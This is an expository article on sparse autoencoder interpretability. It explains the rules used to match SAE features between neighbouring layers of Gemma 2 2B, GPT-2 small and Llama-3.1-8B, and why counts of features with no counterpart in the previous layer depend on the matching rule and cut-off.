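# Sparse autoencoder features with no counterpart in the previous layer

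## Sparse autoencoders and how their features are matched between layers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers train SAEs on language models because the models' individual neurons are hard to interpret. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The SAE's directions tend to be easier to interpret. For example, one may respond to mentions of Estonia and another to the word "panic". Researchers call each direction a feature (some papers say latent) and the whole list a dictionary.

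Researchers usually train a separate SAE on each layer of a language model, so the resulting dictionaries have no links between them. To find where a feature in layer 12 came from, they have to search layer 11's dictionary for a counterpart, and for many features they find no convincing match. Whether a feature counts as a counterpart depends on the search rule, so a count of unmatched features is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

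### The residual stream

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google on which much of this research rests, the vector has 2,304 numbers and passes through 26 layers. Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the MLP block (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, and the running total is the residual stream. *MoRFI* (2026) gives the step from layer $\ell-1$ to layer $\ell$ as

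$$b^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h^{\ell-1})), \qquad h^{\ell} = b^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(b^{\ell})),$$

where LayerNorm rescales the vector before a block processes it. Leaving out what happens inside the blocks, the vector after a layer is the vector before it plus an attention output plus an MLP output: $h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$.

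Because each block adds its output to the residual stream, anything present in the stream before a layer is still there afterwards unless a block adds something that cancels it. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) also note in *Gemma Scope* that a single attention or MLP block typically contributes only a small fraction of the residual stream. Most features should therefore have a near-identical counterpart one layer earlier. If a feature has none, a block may have written something new, or the comparison may have missed a counterpart that exists.

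### What an SAE computes

Take the vector $x$ of length $n$ for one token at one layer. An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns $x$ into a list of feature activations $f(x)$, and a decoder, which turns the activations back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The list $f(x)$ has $F$ entries, one per feature, where $F$ is the dictionary width. $F$ is much larger than $n$. For example, the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 2 2B have 16,384 features for 2,304 dimensions. Each feature $i$ has two vectors. The first, $e_i$, is row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and determines which inputs activate the feature. The second, $d_i$, is column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. It is called the decoder direction, and the feature adds it to the reconstruction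 when active. The two vectors are often identical at the start of training but can diverge afterwards.

Only a few of an SAE's features are active at a time. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) compares SAEs across layers, and at layers 5 to 24 these SAEs have on average 68 to 83 active features per token. The activation function $\sigma$ and the training loss together produce this sparsity, and three combinations of the two are common.

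| Activation | Which values it keeps | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | all positive ones | $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_1$ |
| TopK | the $K$ largest | $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2$ |
| JumpReLU | those above a learned threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature | $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$ |

The first term of each loss measures reconstruction error. The second, where there is one, is a sparsity penalty weighted by $\lambda$. It uses either $\lVert f\rVert_1$, the sum of the activations, or $\lVert f\rVert_0$, the number of active features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaces ReLU with TopK partly because the $\lVert f\rVert_1$ penalty pushes every activation towards zero, including those that should be large. TopK needs no penalty but allows the same number of active features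 on every token. JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope uses, lets that number vary.

After each update, the training code rescales every decoder vector to length 1. *Llama Scope* (2024), the report on a suite of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, explains that without this step the network could shrink its activations and compensate with longer decoder vectors. The rescaling also simplifies matching, because the inner product of two decoder vectors then equals the cosine of the angle between them.

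### Why each dictionary has its own numbering

Swapping entries 5 and 900 of a dictionary everywhere (in the rows of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, the biases, the thresholds and the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$) only reorders the terms of the reconstruction sum, so the loss does not change. Training therefore doesn't favor any particular order, and a feature's number depends on the random starting weights. Feature 14,548 of layer 24 has no special relation to feature 14,548 of layer 23. Balagansky and colleagues started from the idea that two layers may have similar features in a different order.

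Two SAEs trained on the same layer can differ in which features they contain, as well as in how they number them. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained SAEs several times on the same activations, changing only the random seed. Under a strict matching rule, fewer than 4% of features in one run had a match in another. These SAEs were trained on only 1.5 million tokens, compared with at least 4 billion for Gemma Scope, and better-trained SAEs may agree more.

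Some newer methods link features across layers during training. A crosscoder, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, learns one shared set of features for several layers and gives each feature a separate decoder direction per layer, so a feature has the same number in every layer. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) instead trains each layer's features to predict those of the next. Ordinary SAEs learn only to reconstruct their own layer, so their features have to be matched after training.

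### Matching by direction

The simplest rule compares decoder directions. For a target feature $i$ in layer $L$, compute its cosine similarity with every decoder direction of layer $L-1$ and take the highest:

$$j^{*} = \arg\max_{k}\; d_i^{(L)} \cdot d_k^{(L-1)}.$$

Choosing feature $j^{*}$ as the predecessor is called top-1 matching, and it is the main method in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025). Top-k matching keeps the $k$ best candidates instead of one. Top-1 matching is many-to-one, since each target receives exactly one predecessor but several targets may share the same one. Some earlier features may not be the predecessor of any target. Top-1 matching assigns a predecessor even when the best cosine is low, so a feature counts as unmatched by direction only if its best cosine falls below a chosen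 cut-off.

The squared cosine is easier to judge than the cosine because it is the share of the target's squared length that lies along the predecessor. A cosine of 0.9 means a share of 81%, 0.7 means about half, and 0.3 means 9%.

Top-1 matching needs only the weights of the two SAEs and no text, so it takes little compute. It assumes that the two dictionaries are in the same space. Laptev and colleagues therefore could not use Gemma Scope's ready-made attention SAEs, which work on 2,048-dimensional vectors taken before the attention block's final linear step, and had to train their own on the output that the block adds to the residual stream. Equal dimensions do not guarantee a shared space, either. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, warned that the internal organisation of the residual stream may drift from layer to layer. The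 same meaning would then have a different direction, and the cosine would understate how closely two features are related. They tried the measure on GPT-2 small, found the early results unpromising and dropped it. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, add that a cosine does not test whether the two features are ever active on the same token, whether one changes the other, or whether their relation depends on what else is in the stream.

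SAE Match, the method of Balagansky and colleagues, looks at the whole dictionary at once and insists on one-to-one pairs. It searches for the permutation $\pi$, a complete reshuffling of the earlier dictionary's numbering, that makes the paired directions as close as possible in squared error:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \sum_{i=1}^{F} \left\lVert d_i^{(L)} - d_{\pi(i)}^{(L-1)} \right\rVert^2 .$$

Expanding the square gives $\lVert d_i\rVert^2 + \lVert d_{\pi(i)}\rVert^2 - 2\,d_i\cdot d_{\pi(i)}$. The first two terms have the same total for every permutation, so minimising the error means maximising the sum of the inner products. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard solvers can solve. In their experiments, the three researchers also included the encoder weights in the error, although decoder weights alone did about as well and encoder weights alone did badly.

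One-to-one matching makes the strong assumption that both dictionaries hold the same features and that no feature splits, merges or appears. Where this assumption fails, the solver must still pair the leftover features with something. A target's best candidate can also be assigned to another target, leaving it with a worse partner than top-1 matching would have found. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features do not match one-to-one.

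SAE Match has a second ingredient, parameter folding, which concerns scale. The vectors of the residual stream grow longer with depth, and the JumpReLU thresholds $\theta_i$ grow with them, but the unit-length decoder directions do not reflect this. Folding moves the threshold into the weights:

$$e_i' = \frac{e_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad b_i' = \frac{b_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad d_i' = \theta_i\, d_i, \qquad \theta_i' = 1.$$

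Folding divides each activation by $\theta_i$ and multiplies its decoder vector by $\theta_i$, so the SAE's output stays the same. The decoder vectors now have different lengths, and the sum that the solver maximises becomes $\sum_i \theta_i^{(L)}\theta_{\pi(i)}^{(L-1)}\cos(d_i^{(L)}, d_{\pi(i)}^{(L-1)})$. Features with high thresholds therefore weigh more, and pairing them with each other raises the sum. The evidence that this helps is mixed. One of the tests in its favour measured the error in the folded scale, which gives folded matching an advantage by construction, though a separate test, in which a language model compared written descriptions of the paired features, also favoured it. Laptev and colleagues later found that folding hardly changed the quality of the permutation, and that plain top-1 matching was better at carrying one layer's features over to the next than permutation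 matching with or without folding.

Mutual nearest neighbours is a stricter rule that counts a pair only if each feature is the other's best match and their cosine exceeds a cut-off. Borobia and colleagues used it with a cut-off of 0.7 to compare models before and after pruning (removing a share of a model's weights), but it could also be used between layers. Like the other directional rules, it needs only weights. It assumes that a true counterpart is exclusive, so the pairs it accepts are reliable, but it can miss counterparts in families of similar features, where only one member can be the best match.

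All of these rules compare what two features write. Kaneko and colleagues instead compare what the earlier feature writes with what the later one detects. They compute the matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(L)}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(L-1)}$, whose entry for a pair is $e_i^{(L)}\cdot d_k^{(L-1)}$. This entry is how much one unit of the earlier feature would raise the later feature's input before the activation function if the layer in between added nothing. The method requires no text either. They describe what it measures as potential coupling, since it ignores the biases and the competition among features to stay active.

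### Matching by activity

A different approach ignores directions and asks which features are active on the same tokens. Balcells and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of text through GPT-2 small, whose SAEs have 24,576 features per layer, and computed four measures for every pair of features in neighbouring layers. One is the Pearson correlation of the two activations. For the other three they counted a feature as active when it reached at least 20% of its own maximum:

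- necessity, the share of the later feature's active tokens on which the earlier feature is active too;
- sufficiency, the share of the earlier feature's active tokens on which the later feature is active too;
- Jaccard similarity, the tokens where both are active as a share of those where at least one is.

Necessity can differ sharply from sufficiency and Jaccard similarity when a general feature feeds a specific one. Suppose the earlier feature is active on 4,000 tokens, the later one on 1,000, and both together on 990. Necessity is 0.99 (990/1,000), while sufficiency (990/4,000) and Jaccard similarity (990/4,010) are both about 0.25. The later feature therefore has an excellent counterpart by necessity but a weak one by the other two measures.

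These measures have a major advantage over cosine similarity because they do not assume that directions stay the same between layers. However, they need a lot of data because features are active so rarely that most pairs are almost never active together. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs were active together ten times or fewer in 2 million tokens, and 86% still were in 10 million. A correlation based on so few shared tokens may be due to chance. The results also depend on the text, so a feature that responds to Python code will appear inactive in a collection of children's stories. As Balcells and colleagues stress, co-activity does not prove influence, because two features can respond to the same word through unrelated mechanisms.

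### Three scores for a target feature

The rules so far look for a predecessor in one place, the residual stream of the layer before. But a layer adds two outputs to that stream, and a feature could have come from either. Laptev and colleagues therefore use dictionaries from three places: the previous residual stream ($R$), the current layer's MLP output ($M$) and its attention output ($A$). For a target with decoder direction $d$, the score for each place $P$ is the best cosine found there:

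$$s^{(P)} = \max_{k}\; d\cdot d_k^{(P)}, \qquad P\in\{R, M, A\}.$$

They then sort targets into four cases. If $s^{(R)}$ is high and the other two are low, the feature probably already existed and the layer passed it on, so they call it translated. If $s^{(R)}$ is high and so is $s^{(M)}$ or $s^{(A)}$, a block probably modified an existing feature, and they call the result processed. If $s^{(R)}$ is low and $s^{(M)}$ or $s^{(A)}$ is high, this suggests that a block created the feature, and they call it newborn. If all three are low, they say only that maximum cosine similarity alone does not easily explain the feature.

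The scheme has no fixed thresholds for high and low scores, and the cut-offs differ by layer, which leaves room for judgment. For example, the researchers class a layer 7 feature about measurements in particle physics as processed because the earlier features in the same chain also concern physics and experiments. Its scores are $s^{(M)} = 0.82$ and $s^{(R)} = 0.30$. These scores alone would suggest a newborn feature, since an $s^{(R)}$ of 0.30 leaves 91% of its squared length unaccounted for by the earlier feature.

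The four cases depend only on weights. The same researchers then run text through the model and check which of a target feature's three assigned predecessors are active on a token where the target is active. If none is, they put the target in a group labelled "From nowhere". This grouping depends on activity rather than direction, so a feature can be in the group even if it has a predecessor with a cosine of 0.9. On another token, the same feature may have an active predecessor and fall into a different group.

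### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, the residual stream has four dimensions. The previous layer's dictionary contains $r_1 = (1,0,0,0)$ and $r_2 = (0,1,0,0)$, the MLP dictionary contains only $m_1 = (0,0,1,0)$, and the attention dictionary contains only $a_1 = (0,0,0,1)$. The layer under study has five features, each of length 1. With a cut-off of 0.55 for a high score, the features sort as follows.

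| Target | Direction | $s^{(R)}$ | $s^{(M)}$ | $s^{(A)}$ | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | (0.96, 0.28, 0, 0) | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | translated |
| $t_2$ | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | translated |
| $t_3$ | (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | processed |
| $t_4$ | (0, 0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0 | newborn |
| $t_5$ | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | not explained |

Raising the cut-off to 0.65 changes $t_3$ from processed to newborn, and lowering it to 0.45 makes $t_5$ processed. Whatever the cut-off, $t_5$ is exactly half the sum of $r_1$, $r_2$, $m_1$ and $a_1$, but matching each feature to its single best candidate does not reveal this.

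The choice of rule matters as much as the cut-off. If we match only $t_1$ and $t_2$ to $r_1$ and $r_2$, top-1 matching pairs both with $r_1$, with cosines of 0.96 and 0.80. A one-to-one permutation has to use each partner once, so it picks the pairing with the higher total cosine. That is $t_1$–$r_1$ and $t_2$–$r_2$, which total 0.96 + 0.60 = 1.56, compared with 0.28 + 0.80 = 1.08 for the crossed pairs, so $t_2$ gets the weaker partner $r_2$. Mutual nearest neighbours matches $t_1$ with $r_1$ but leaves $t_2$ unmatched, because the nearest neighbour of $t_2$ is $r_1$, whose own nearest neighbour is $t_1$.

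Folding can change which permutation the solver picks. If $r_1$ and $t_2$ have a threshold of 2, and $r_2$ and $t_1$ a threshold of 1, the straight pairs score 2 × 0.96 + 2 × 0.60 = 3.12 and the crossed pairs score 1 × 0.28 + 4 × 0.80 = 3.48. The solver picks the crossed pairs, so $t_1$ is matched to $r_2$ (cosine 0.28) instead of its nearly perfect counterpart $r_1$ (cosine 0.96).

A feature can also be unmatched because its predecessor is inactive. If the stream before the layer carries only 1.5 units along $r_1$ on some token, $r_1$ is below its threshold of 2 and counts as inactive. If the layer then adds enough along that direction to activate $t_2$, $t_2$ is unmatched by activity on that token, even though its cosine with $r_1$ is 0.80.

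### How much similarity chance alone produces

Top-1 matching picks the best of thousands of candidates, and the best of thousands will look somewhat similar even if none is related to the target. To see how similar, suppose the decoder directions were random. The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which for 2,304 dimensions is 1/48, or about 0.021. The largest of $F$ such draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2\ln F}$ standard deviations above the average. For a dictionary of 16,384 features,

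$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 16384}{2304}} \approx \frac{4.41}{48} \approx 0.09.$$

The approximation is slightly high, and a more accurate one gives 0.083. The number of features matters little because it enters through a logarithm. With about a million features, 64 times as many, the figure rises only to 0.11. The model's dimension matters more. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and with 24,576 features per layer, chance alone gives about 0.16.

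A cosine of 0.5 or 0.7 is thus far higher than random directions would produce. Matches accepted at lower cut-offs are more doubtful. When Laptev and colleagues built chains of features for steering a model's output, they cut a chain where $s^{(R)}$ fell below 0.5 but kept MLP and attention features with cosines as low as 0.15, which is less than twice the random level.

The true level for unrelated features is almost certainly higher, because real dictionaries are not random. An SAE learns from activations that lie more along some directions than others, and its features come in families. In several groups of related features that Balcells and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, members from the same layer had cosines of at least 0.75 with each other. This crowding has an effect like that of reducing the number of dimensions. If the directions of both dictionaries were spread over only 256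 dimensions, a number chosen for illustration, the formula would give 0.28, and the cosine of 0.30 between the layer 7 physics feature and its predecessor would be about what we would expect by chance.

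## How many features have no match in the layer before

Researchers have counted different things, so there is no single figure for how many features lack a match. In GPT-2 small, more than half of the features in each layer have no counterpart in the layer before whose activation rises and falls almost exactly with their own. In Gemma 2 2B, researchers checked three assigned predecessors for every active feature, and the most common result was that all three were inactive. Counterparts become rarer towards the end of GPT-2 small but more common towards the end of Gemma 2 2B.

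### Unmatched by direction and unmatched by activity

In Laptev and colleagues' scheme, a feature is unmatched by direction if $s^{(R)}$, $s^{(M)}$ and $s^{(A)}$ are all low, which does not depend on the text the model reads. A feature is unmatched by activity on a particular token if none of its assigned predecessors is active on that token.

A feature can be unmatched in one sense and matched in the other. The table shows three hypothetical features, each on one token, with 0.5 as the cut-off for a high score.

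| Target feature | $s^{(R)}$ | $s^{(M)}$ | $s^{(A)}$ | Active predecessors | By direction | By activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "evidence" in court cases | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | residual stream | unmatched | matched |
| the word "panic" | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.15 | none | matched | unmatched |
| closing brackets in code | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | none | unmatched | unmatched |

The court feature might be a narrower version of an earlier feature for "evidence" in any context. Their directions differ too much to pass the cut-off, but the earlier feature is active whenever a text mentions evidence in court. The "panic" feature has almost the same direction as its predecessor, but on this token the predecessor stays below its threshold.

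Matching by activity counts any active assigned predecessor as a match, even one with a low cosine similarity, so an unrelated feature could match by accident. This should be rare. If 75 of 16,384 features are active on each token, a feature picked at random is active on about 0.5% of tokens, and at least one of three such features is active on about 1.4%. Features that are active on a large share of tokens would match by accident more often.

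Laptev and colleagues do not count how many features have low values on all three scores. The most detailed measurements of matching by direction come from SAE Match, the one-to-one method of Balagansky and colleagues.

### How good the pairs are in Gemma 2 2B

SAE Match gives every feature a partner, so only the quality of the pairs can vary. Balagansky and colleagues judged that quality in two main ways. They took descriptions of both features from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of SAE features, and had the language model GPT-4o mini label each pair as SAME, MAYBE or DIFFERENT in meaning. Each experiment involved about 1,600 comparisons. They also ran web text, Wikipedia articles and code through the model whose features were being matched, and measured how likely a pair's two features were to be active together.

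In the first layers, almost no pairs were labeled SAME. The share began to rise after layer 10. Joint activity followed a similar pattern but did not fall to zero in the early layers, so some early pairs have a real connection that the labels do not show. The researchers suggest that early features may respond to several unrelated things, which would make short descriptions of them unreliable.

Their main explanation, however, is that the early SAEs differ in sparsity. In layers 0 to 4, the SAEs have on average 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125 active features per token. Layer 2 therefore has 82 more active features than layer 3 on average, so one-to-one matching must pair at least that many active features with inactive ones. When the researchers chose SAEs with more similar averages, the matched features approximated the next layer's vectors much better. But uneven sparsity can only be part of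 the explanation, because the averages are already steady in layers 5 to 9, at 68 to 73, and the labels improve only after layer 10.

The squared error between two paired decoder vectors was a useful guide to whether they share a meaning. When Balagansky and colleagues sorted the pairs between layers 19 and 20 by this error, pairs with a small error had similar meanings, while features in the pairs with the largest errors had no similar partner. The labels from GPT-4o mini were consistent with this in the three pairs of layers where the researchers compared them. However, folded decoder vectors are longer in some layers than in others, which makes the errors larger in those layers too. An error that indicates a poor match in one layer may be ordinary in another, so no single cut-off works for the whole model.

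The researchers therefore set their error thresholds as quantiles. For a quantile $q$, they split the active features of layer $L-1$ into those whose pair has an error below the quantile, with activations $f_q^{-}$, and the rest, with activations $f_q^{+}$. The low-error features received the decoder directions of their partners in layer $L$, and the others kept their own:

$$\hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(L-1)} f_q^{+} + W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(L)} f_q^{-} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(L)}.$$

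At $q=1$ every feature takes its partner's direction, and at $q=0$ none does. The researchers then measured how much variance $\hat{h}$ explained in layer $L$'s real vectors. $\hat{h}$ generally explained more variance when the pairs they used had lower error, though the result changed little among pairs with large errors. This supports using the error to rank pairs, but the method can't count unmatched features, because a quantile always puts a fixed share of pairs on each side. If $q=0.8$, 20% of pairs are above the threshold whether the two dictionaries fit well or badly.

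#### Skipping a layer

Balagansky and colleagues also tested the pairs by using them to replace a layer. They encoded the vector before the layer, gave each feature's activation to its partner in the next dictionary and decoded the result. The model then continued from this approximation without running the layer. This barely worsened the model's predictions from layer 10 onwards, except at the last layer on code, but it worsened them more in earlier layers. They concluded that the matched features have similar meanings.

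A comparison with a simpler method weakens this conclusion for the later layers. They decoded the earlier vector with its own SAE and used the result as the next layer's vector, without exchanging features for their partners. Matching did about as well as this in the later layers, so the good results after layer 10 may largely reflect how little one layer changes the residual stream. The early layers are more informative. Exchanging features for their partners there gave a worse approximation than leaving them alone, which suggests that many of the pairs were wrong.

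#### The effect of sparsity

The number of good pairs between the same two layers also depends on which SAEs a researcher picks. Gemma Scope includes several SAEs for the same layer that differ in how many features are active at a time. Balagansky and colleagues compared five sparsity levels for layers 20 and 21. Explained variance peaked at about 70 active features per token when features were matched, but had no such peak without matching. They suggest that an SAE with too few active features loses information, while one with more than 100 has too many to match them all correctly.

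Even good matches weaken as the distance between layers grows. The researchers compared features in layers 10, 12 and 20 with their partners in each later layer, scoring DIFFERENT as 1, MAYBE as 2 and SAME as 3. The average score fell gradually, and similarity remained substantial for about five layers. A feature may therefore match its predecessor well at every step and still have little in common with the feature at the start of the chain.

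### The "From nowhere" group

Laptev and colleagues counted how often features are unmatched by activity. They used Gemma 2 2B with the Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 features for the residual stream and the MLP outputs, plus their own attention SAEs. The text came from four datasets:

- FineWeb, a collection of general web text;
- TinyStories, short stories written by language models;
- AutoMathText, a collection of mathematical texts;
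- Python code from GitHub.

They drew 250 samples from each dataset and five random tokens from each sample, excluding the special token that opens a text, for a total of 5,000 tokens. For every feature active on a token, in every layer, they checked which of its three top-1 predecessors were also active. This gives eight groups. For example, "From RES" means that only the residual predecessor is active, "From RES & MLP" that only the residual and MLP predecessors are, and "From nowhere" that none is.

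"From nowhere" was the largest of the eight groups. Laptev and colleagues plot its share for each layer and dataset but do not give the numbers. The largest of eight groups can hold just over an eighth of the cases, so the ranking alone does not show that most active features lack an active predecessor.

The experiment also measures shares of activations, not shares of the features in the dictionary. With about 75 active features per token, 5,000 tokens yield about 375,000 activations per layer. A feature active on one token in ten would account for about 500 of these, while one active on one token in 100,000 would probably not appear at all. The results therefore describe common features much better than rare ones.

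#### The pattern across layers and datasets

The mix of groups goes through three stages. It shifts considerably in layers 0 to 5, which Laptev and colleagues describe as a stage dominated by uncertainty, and is fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16 to the last layer, 25, "From RES" grows, while "From MLP" peaks slightly at about layer 18 and then shrinks. The researchers take this to mean that the later layers create fewer new features and mostly pass on existing ones. This is consistent with SAE Match, which found better matches after layer 10, although the two studies are not fully independent because they used the same model and the same family of SAEs.

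Results differed among the four datasets mainly in the later layers. The researchers note that the Python code contains the least natural language and TinyStories the simplest, but do not establish why this would affect the groups.

Laptev and colleagues repeated the count with Llama Scope, the SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, and again found three stages, at layers 0 to 8, 9 to 16 and 17 to 31. "From RES" again grew in the later layers. But the cases were spread much more evenly over the eight groups, and groups with an active attention predecessor, which were rare in Gemma 2 2B, were common. They suspect that they did not train their own attention SAEs for Gemma well enough, and they expect the Llama Scope distribution to be more accurate. If they are right, the Gemma count of "From nowhere" is probably too high, because a feature that came from attention would be counted there whenever the attention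 dictionary lacked the right predecessor and the other two predecessors were inactive.

#### How far the two senses agree

Laptev and colleagues also checked whether groups defined by activity differ in their cosine scores. For each pair of groups in each layer and dataset, they ran the Mann–Whitney U test, a test of whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in another, with a significance threshold of $p<0.001$. Between "From MLP" and "From MLP & ATT", for example, the attention score $s^{(A)}$ differed significantly in 100% of the tests. We would expect this if features with similar directions tend to be active together, since the attention predecessor is active in only one of the two groups.

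However, the same two groups also differed in $s^{(R)}$ in 67% of the tests and in $s^{(M)}$ in 72%, although the residual predecessor is inactive in both groups and the MLP predecessor is active in both. This kind of test can detect very small differences when there are many cases. The results support a link between direction and activity, but they don't show how many "From nowhere" cases also have no match by direction.

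#### Why a feature changes group

A feature's assigned predecessors are fixed, but their activity depends on the text, so the feature can change group from one token to the next. Laptev and colleagues found many such changes. For example, features from the "From ATT" group also appeared in "From RES & ATT" with probability 0.45. The probability of also appearing in "From nowhere" was high too, which the researchers attribute to that group's randomness.

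Suppose that a feature's residual predecessor is active on 70% of the tokens where the feature is active, its MLP predecessor on 40%, independently of the first, and its attention predecessor on none. The feature is then in "From RES" 42% of the time, in "From RES & MLP" 28%, in "From MLP" 12% and in "From nowhere" 18%. Although it has a good predecessor in the residual stream, it has an 86% chance of being in "From nowhere" at least once in ten tokens where it is active. A list of all features that were ever in that group would keep growing with the amount of text, while the group's share of cases would stay about the same. Laptev and colleagues conclude that researchers should estimate the most probable groups for each feature instead of assigning it to one.

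The researchers offer two possible reasons for the size of "From nowhere". Some features may activate sporadically, or the group may be "just a matching error". They tested neither directly. If sporadic activation were the main reason, we might expect most "From nowhere" cases to be weak activations, just above the feature's threshold. Some evidence points to matching error. The researchers found many more active predecessors when they kept the five most similar candidates instead of one, so the size of the group is partly a result of using top-1 matching.

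### Features that appear and disappear in GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues counted unmatched features as a share of the dictionary. Their project summary, *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, presents correlation as a way to estimate how many of a layer's features are new that takes little compute. They treated two features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small as the same if their activations had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.95. A feature "appears" if it has no match in the previous layer, is "passed through" if it has a match in the next layer, and "disappears" if it doesn't.

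More than half of the features appeared and disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in the later layers, or nearly 20,000 of the 24,576 features in each dictionary. The researchers suggest that the earlier layers may build up features for later use, and that the model then drops them from the residual stream.

Other features last for many layers. One chain for the word "panic" runs from layer 0 to layer 6, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 at each step. With a cut-off of 0.98, its first and last links would fail, and the "panic" features in layers 1 and 6 would be counted as having no match in the layer before.

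#### Why the cut-off matters

A correlation of 0.95 is a demanding standard, because it means one feature's activation accounts for about 90% of the variance in the other's. A general feature and a more specific one that depends on it will usually fall well short. In the earlier example, two features are active on 4,000 and 1,000 tokens, with 990 in common. If each feature has the same strength whenever it is active, their correlation is only about 0.5, so the later feature would count as new despite a necessity of 0.99.

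Some of the pairs that Balcells and colleagues list are of this kind. A layer 8 feature for long number sequences has a correlation of 0.82 with a layer 9 feature for phone numbers. The two are clearly related but do not meet the standard for a match. If no other layer 8 feature is closer to the phone number feature, it counts as new in layer 9. Whether that is the right result depends on what we want to know, since layer 9 makes a distinction that the layer 8 feature does not, but layer 8 already has a related feature.

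The researchers chose the cut-off of 0.95 by looking at examples. They began with pairs of features whose correlation was close to 0.5, read GPT-3.5's descriptions of both features and judged whether they meant the same thing. They moved the cut-off up or down depending on the answer, and repeated this until the range was narrow.

This procedure relies on descriptions that are often wrong, as Balcells and colleagues acknowledge. For example, GPT-3.5 described one layer 0 feature as words related to padding or cushioning, but the feature responds to the words "pad" and "pads". Its partner in layer 1 was described as flat objects used for writing or gaming, yet the correlation between the two features is 0.99. Someone who saw only the descriptions might reject this pair. Such mistakes would raise the cut-off and make more features seem new. Vague descriptions could have the opposite effect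 by making different features sound alike, so the overall bias is unclear.

The cut-off may also help explain why the trend across layers differs from the one in Gemma 2 2B. Laptev and colleagues checked only whether a predecessor was active, while a correlation also depends on how strongly it was active. If later layers keep features active on the same tokens but change their relative strengths, "From RES" could grow while fewer pairs reach 0.95. The trends may also differ because the models do, since GPT-2 small has 12 layers and Gemma 2 2B has 26. Applying both measures to the same model would help separate these explanations.

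#### Whether a correlated feature is a source

Two features can be active together without one influencing the other, so Balcells and colleagues also set the earlier feature's activation to zero and measured how much the later feature changed. For each pair of layers and each of their four similarity measures, they sampled ten feature pairs from each of ten similarity ranges. Zeroing the earlier feature had a larger average effect in more similar pairs, but the relation was weak, and weakest for Jaccard similarity.

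The test can also miss real influence. If two earlier features can each activate the same later one, removing just one leaves the later feature active, so neither appears to influence it. Still, the results give some reason to treat a highly correlated earlier feature as a likely source of the later one, not just as a feature that responds to the same words.

#### Whether the next SAE missed the feature

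A feature may seem to disappear because the next layer's SAE fails to represent it, even though the model still carries the information. The missing part should then be in that SAE's reconstruction error, $x-\hat{x}$. To test this, Balcells and colleagues took features that had a necessity below 0.4 with every feature of the next layer. On tokens where such a feature was active, they projected the next layer's error onto the feature's decoder direction. If the SAE had missed the feature, the projection should have grown with the feature's activation.

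They found no evidence of this and concluded that these features no longer exist in the next layer, possibly because they split or merge with others. The check assumes that any remaining information keeps the same direction in the next layer. Otherwise, the projection could be small even though the information is still there.

The researchers ran this check only on features that disappear. The equivalent check for a feature that appears would be to project the previous layer's reconstruction error onto the new feature's direction. A strong relation between the two would mean that the feature was already in the model but missing from the earlier dictionary.

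## When a counterpart exists but the matching rule misses it

Some features count as unmatched even though the previous layer has a counterpart. The matching rule may select another candidate, the counterpart may be inactive on the token, or the earlier SAE may have divided the same information among its features differently. A count of unmatched features includes these matching errors along with the features that the layer created.

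Comparing two SAEs trained on the same layer gives an idea of how common such errors are. Both describe the same vectors, with no layer between them that could create a feature, so the model cannot be the cause when a feature of one SAE has no match in the other.

### Near-ties between candidates

Top-1 matching keeps only the candidate with the highest cosine similarity to the target, even when the second candidate is almost as close. This can leave the target unmatched by activity if the top candidate is inactive on a token where the second is active. A near-tie cannot leave the target unmatched by direction, because both candidates have almost the same cosine similarity to it.

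This is more likely at moderate cosines. If two candidates both have a cosine of $c$ with the target, their cosine with each other can be as low as $2c^2-1$. At $c=0.95$ this minimum is 0.81, so the candidates must be similar and are probably active on many of the same tokens. At $c=0.72$ it is 0.04, so they may have almost nothing in common except their similarity to the target.

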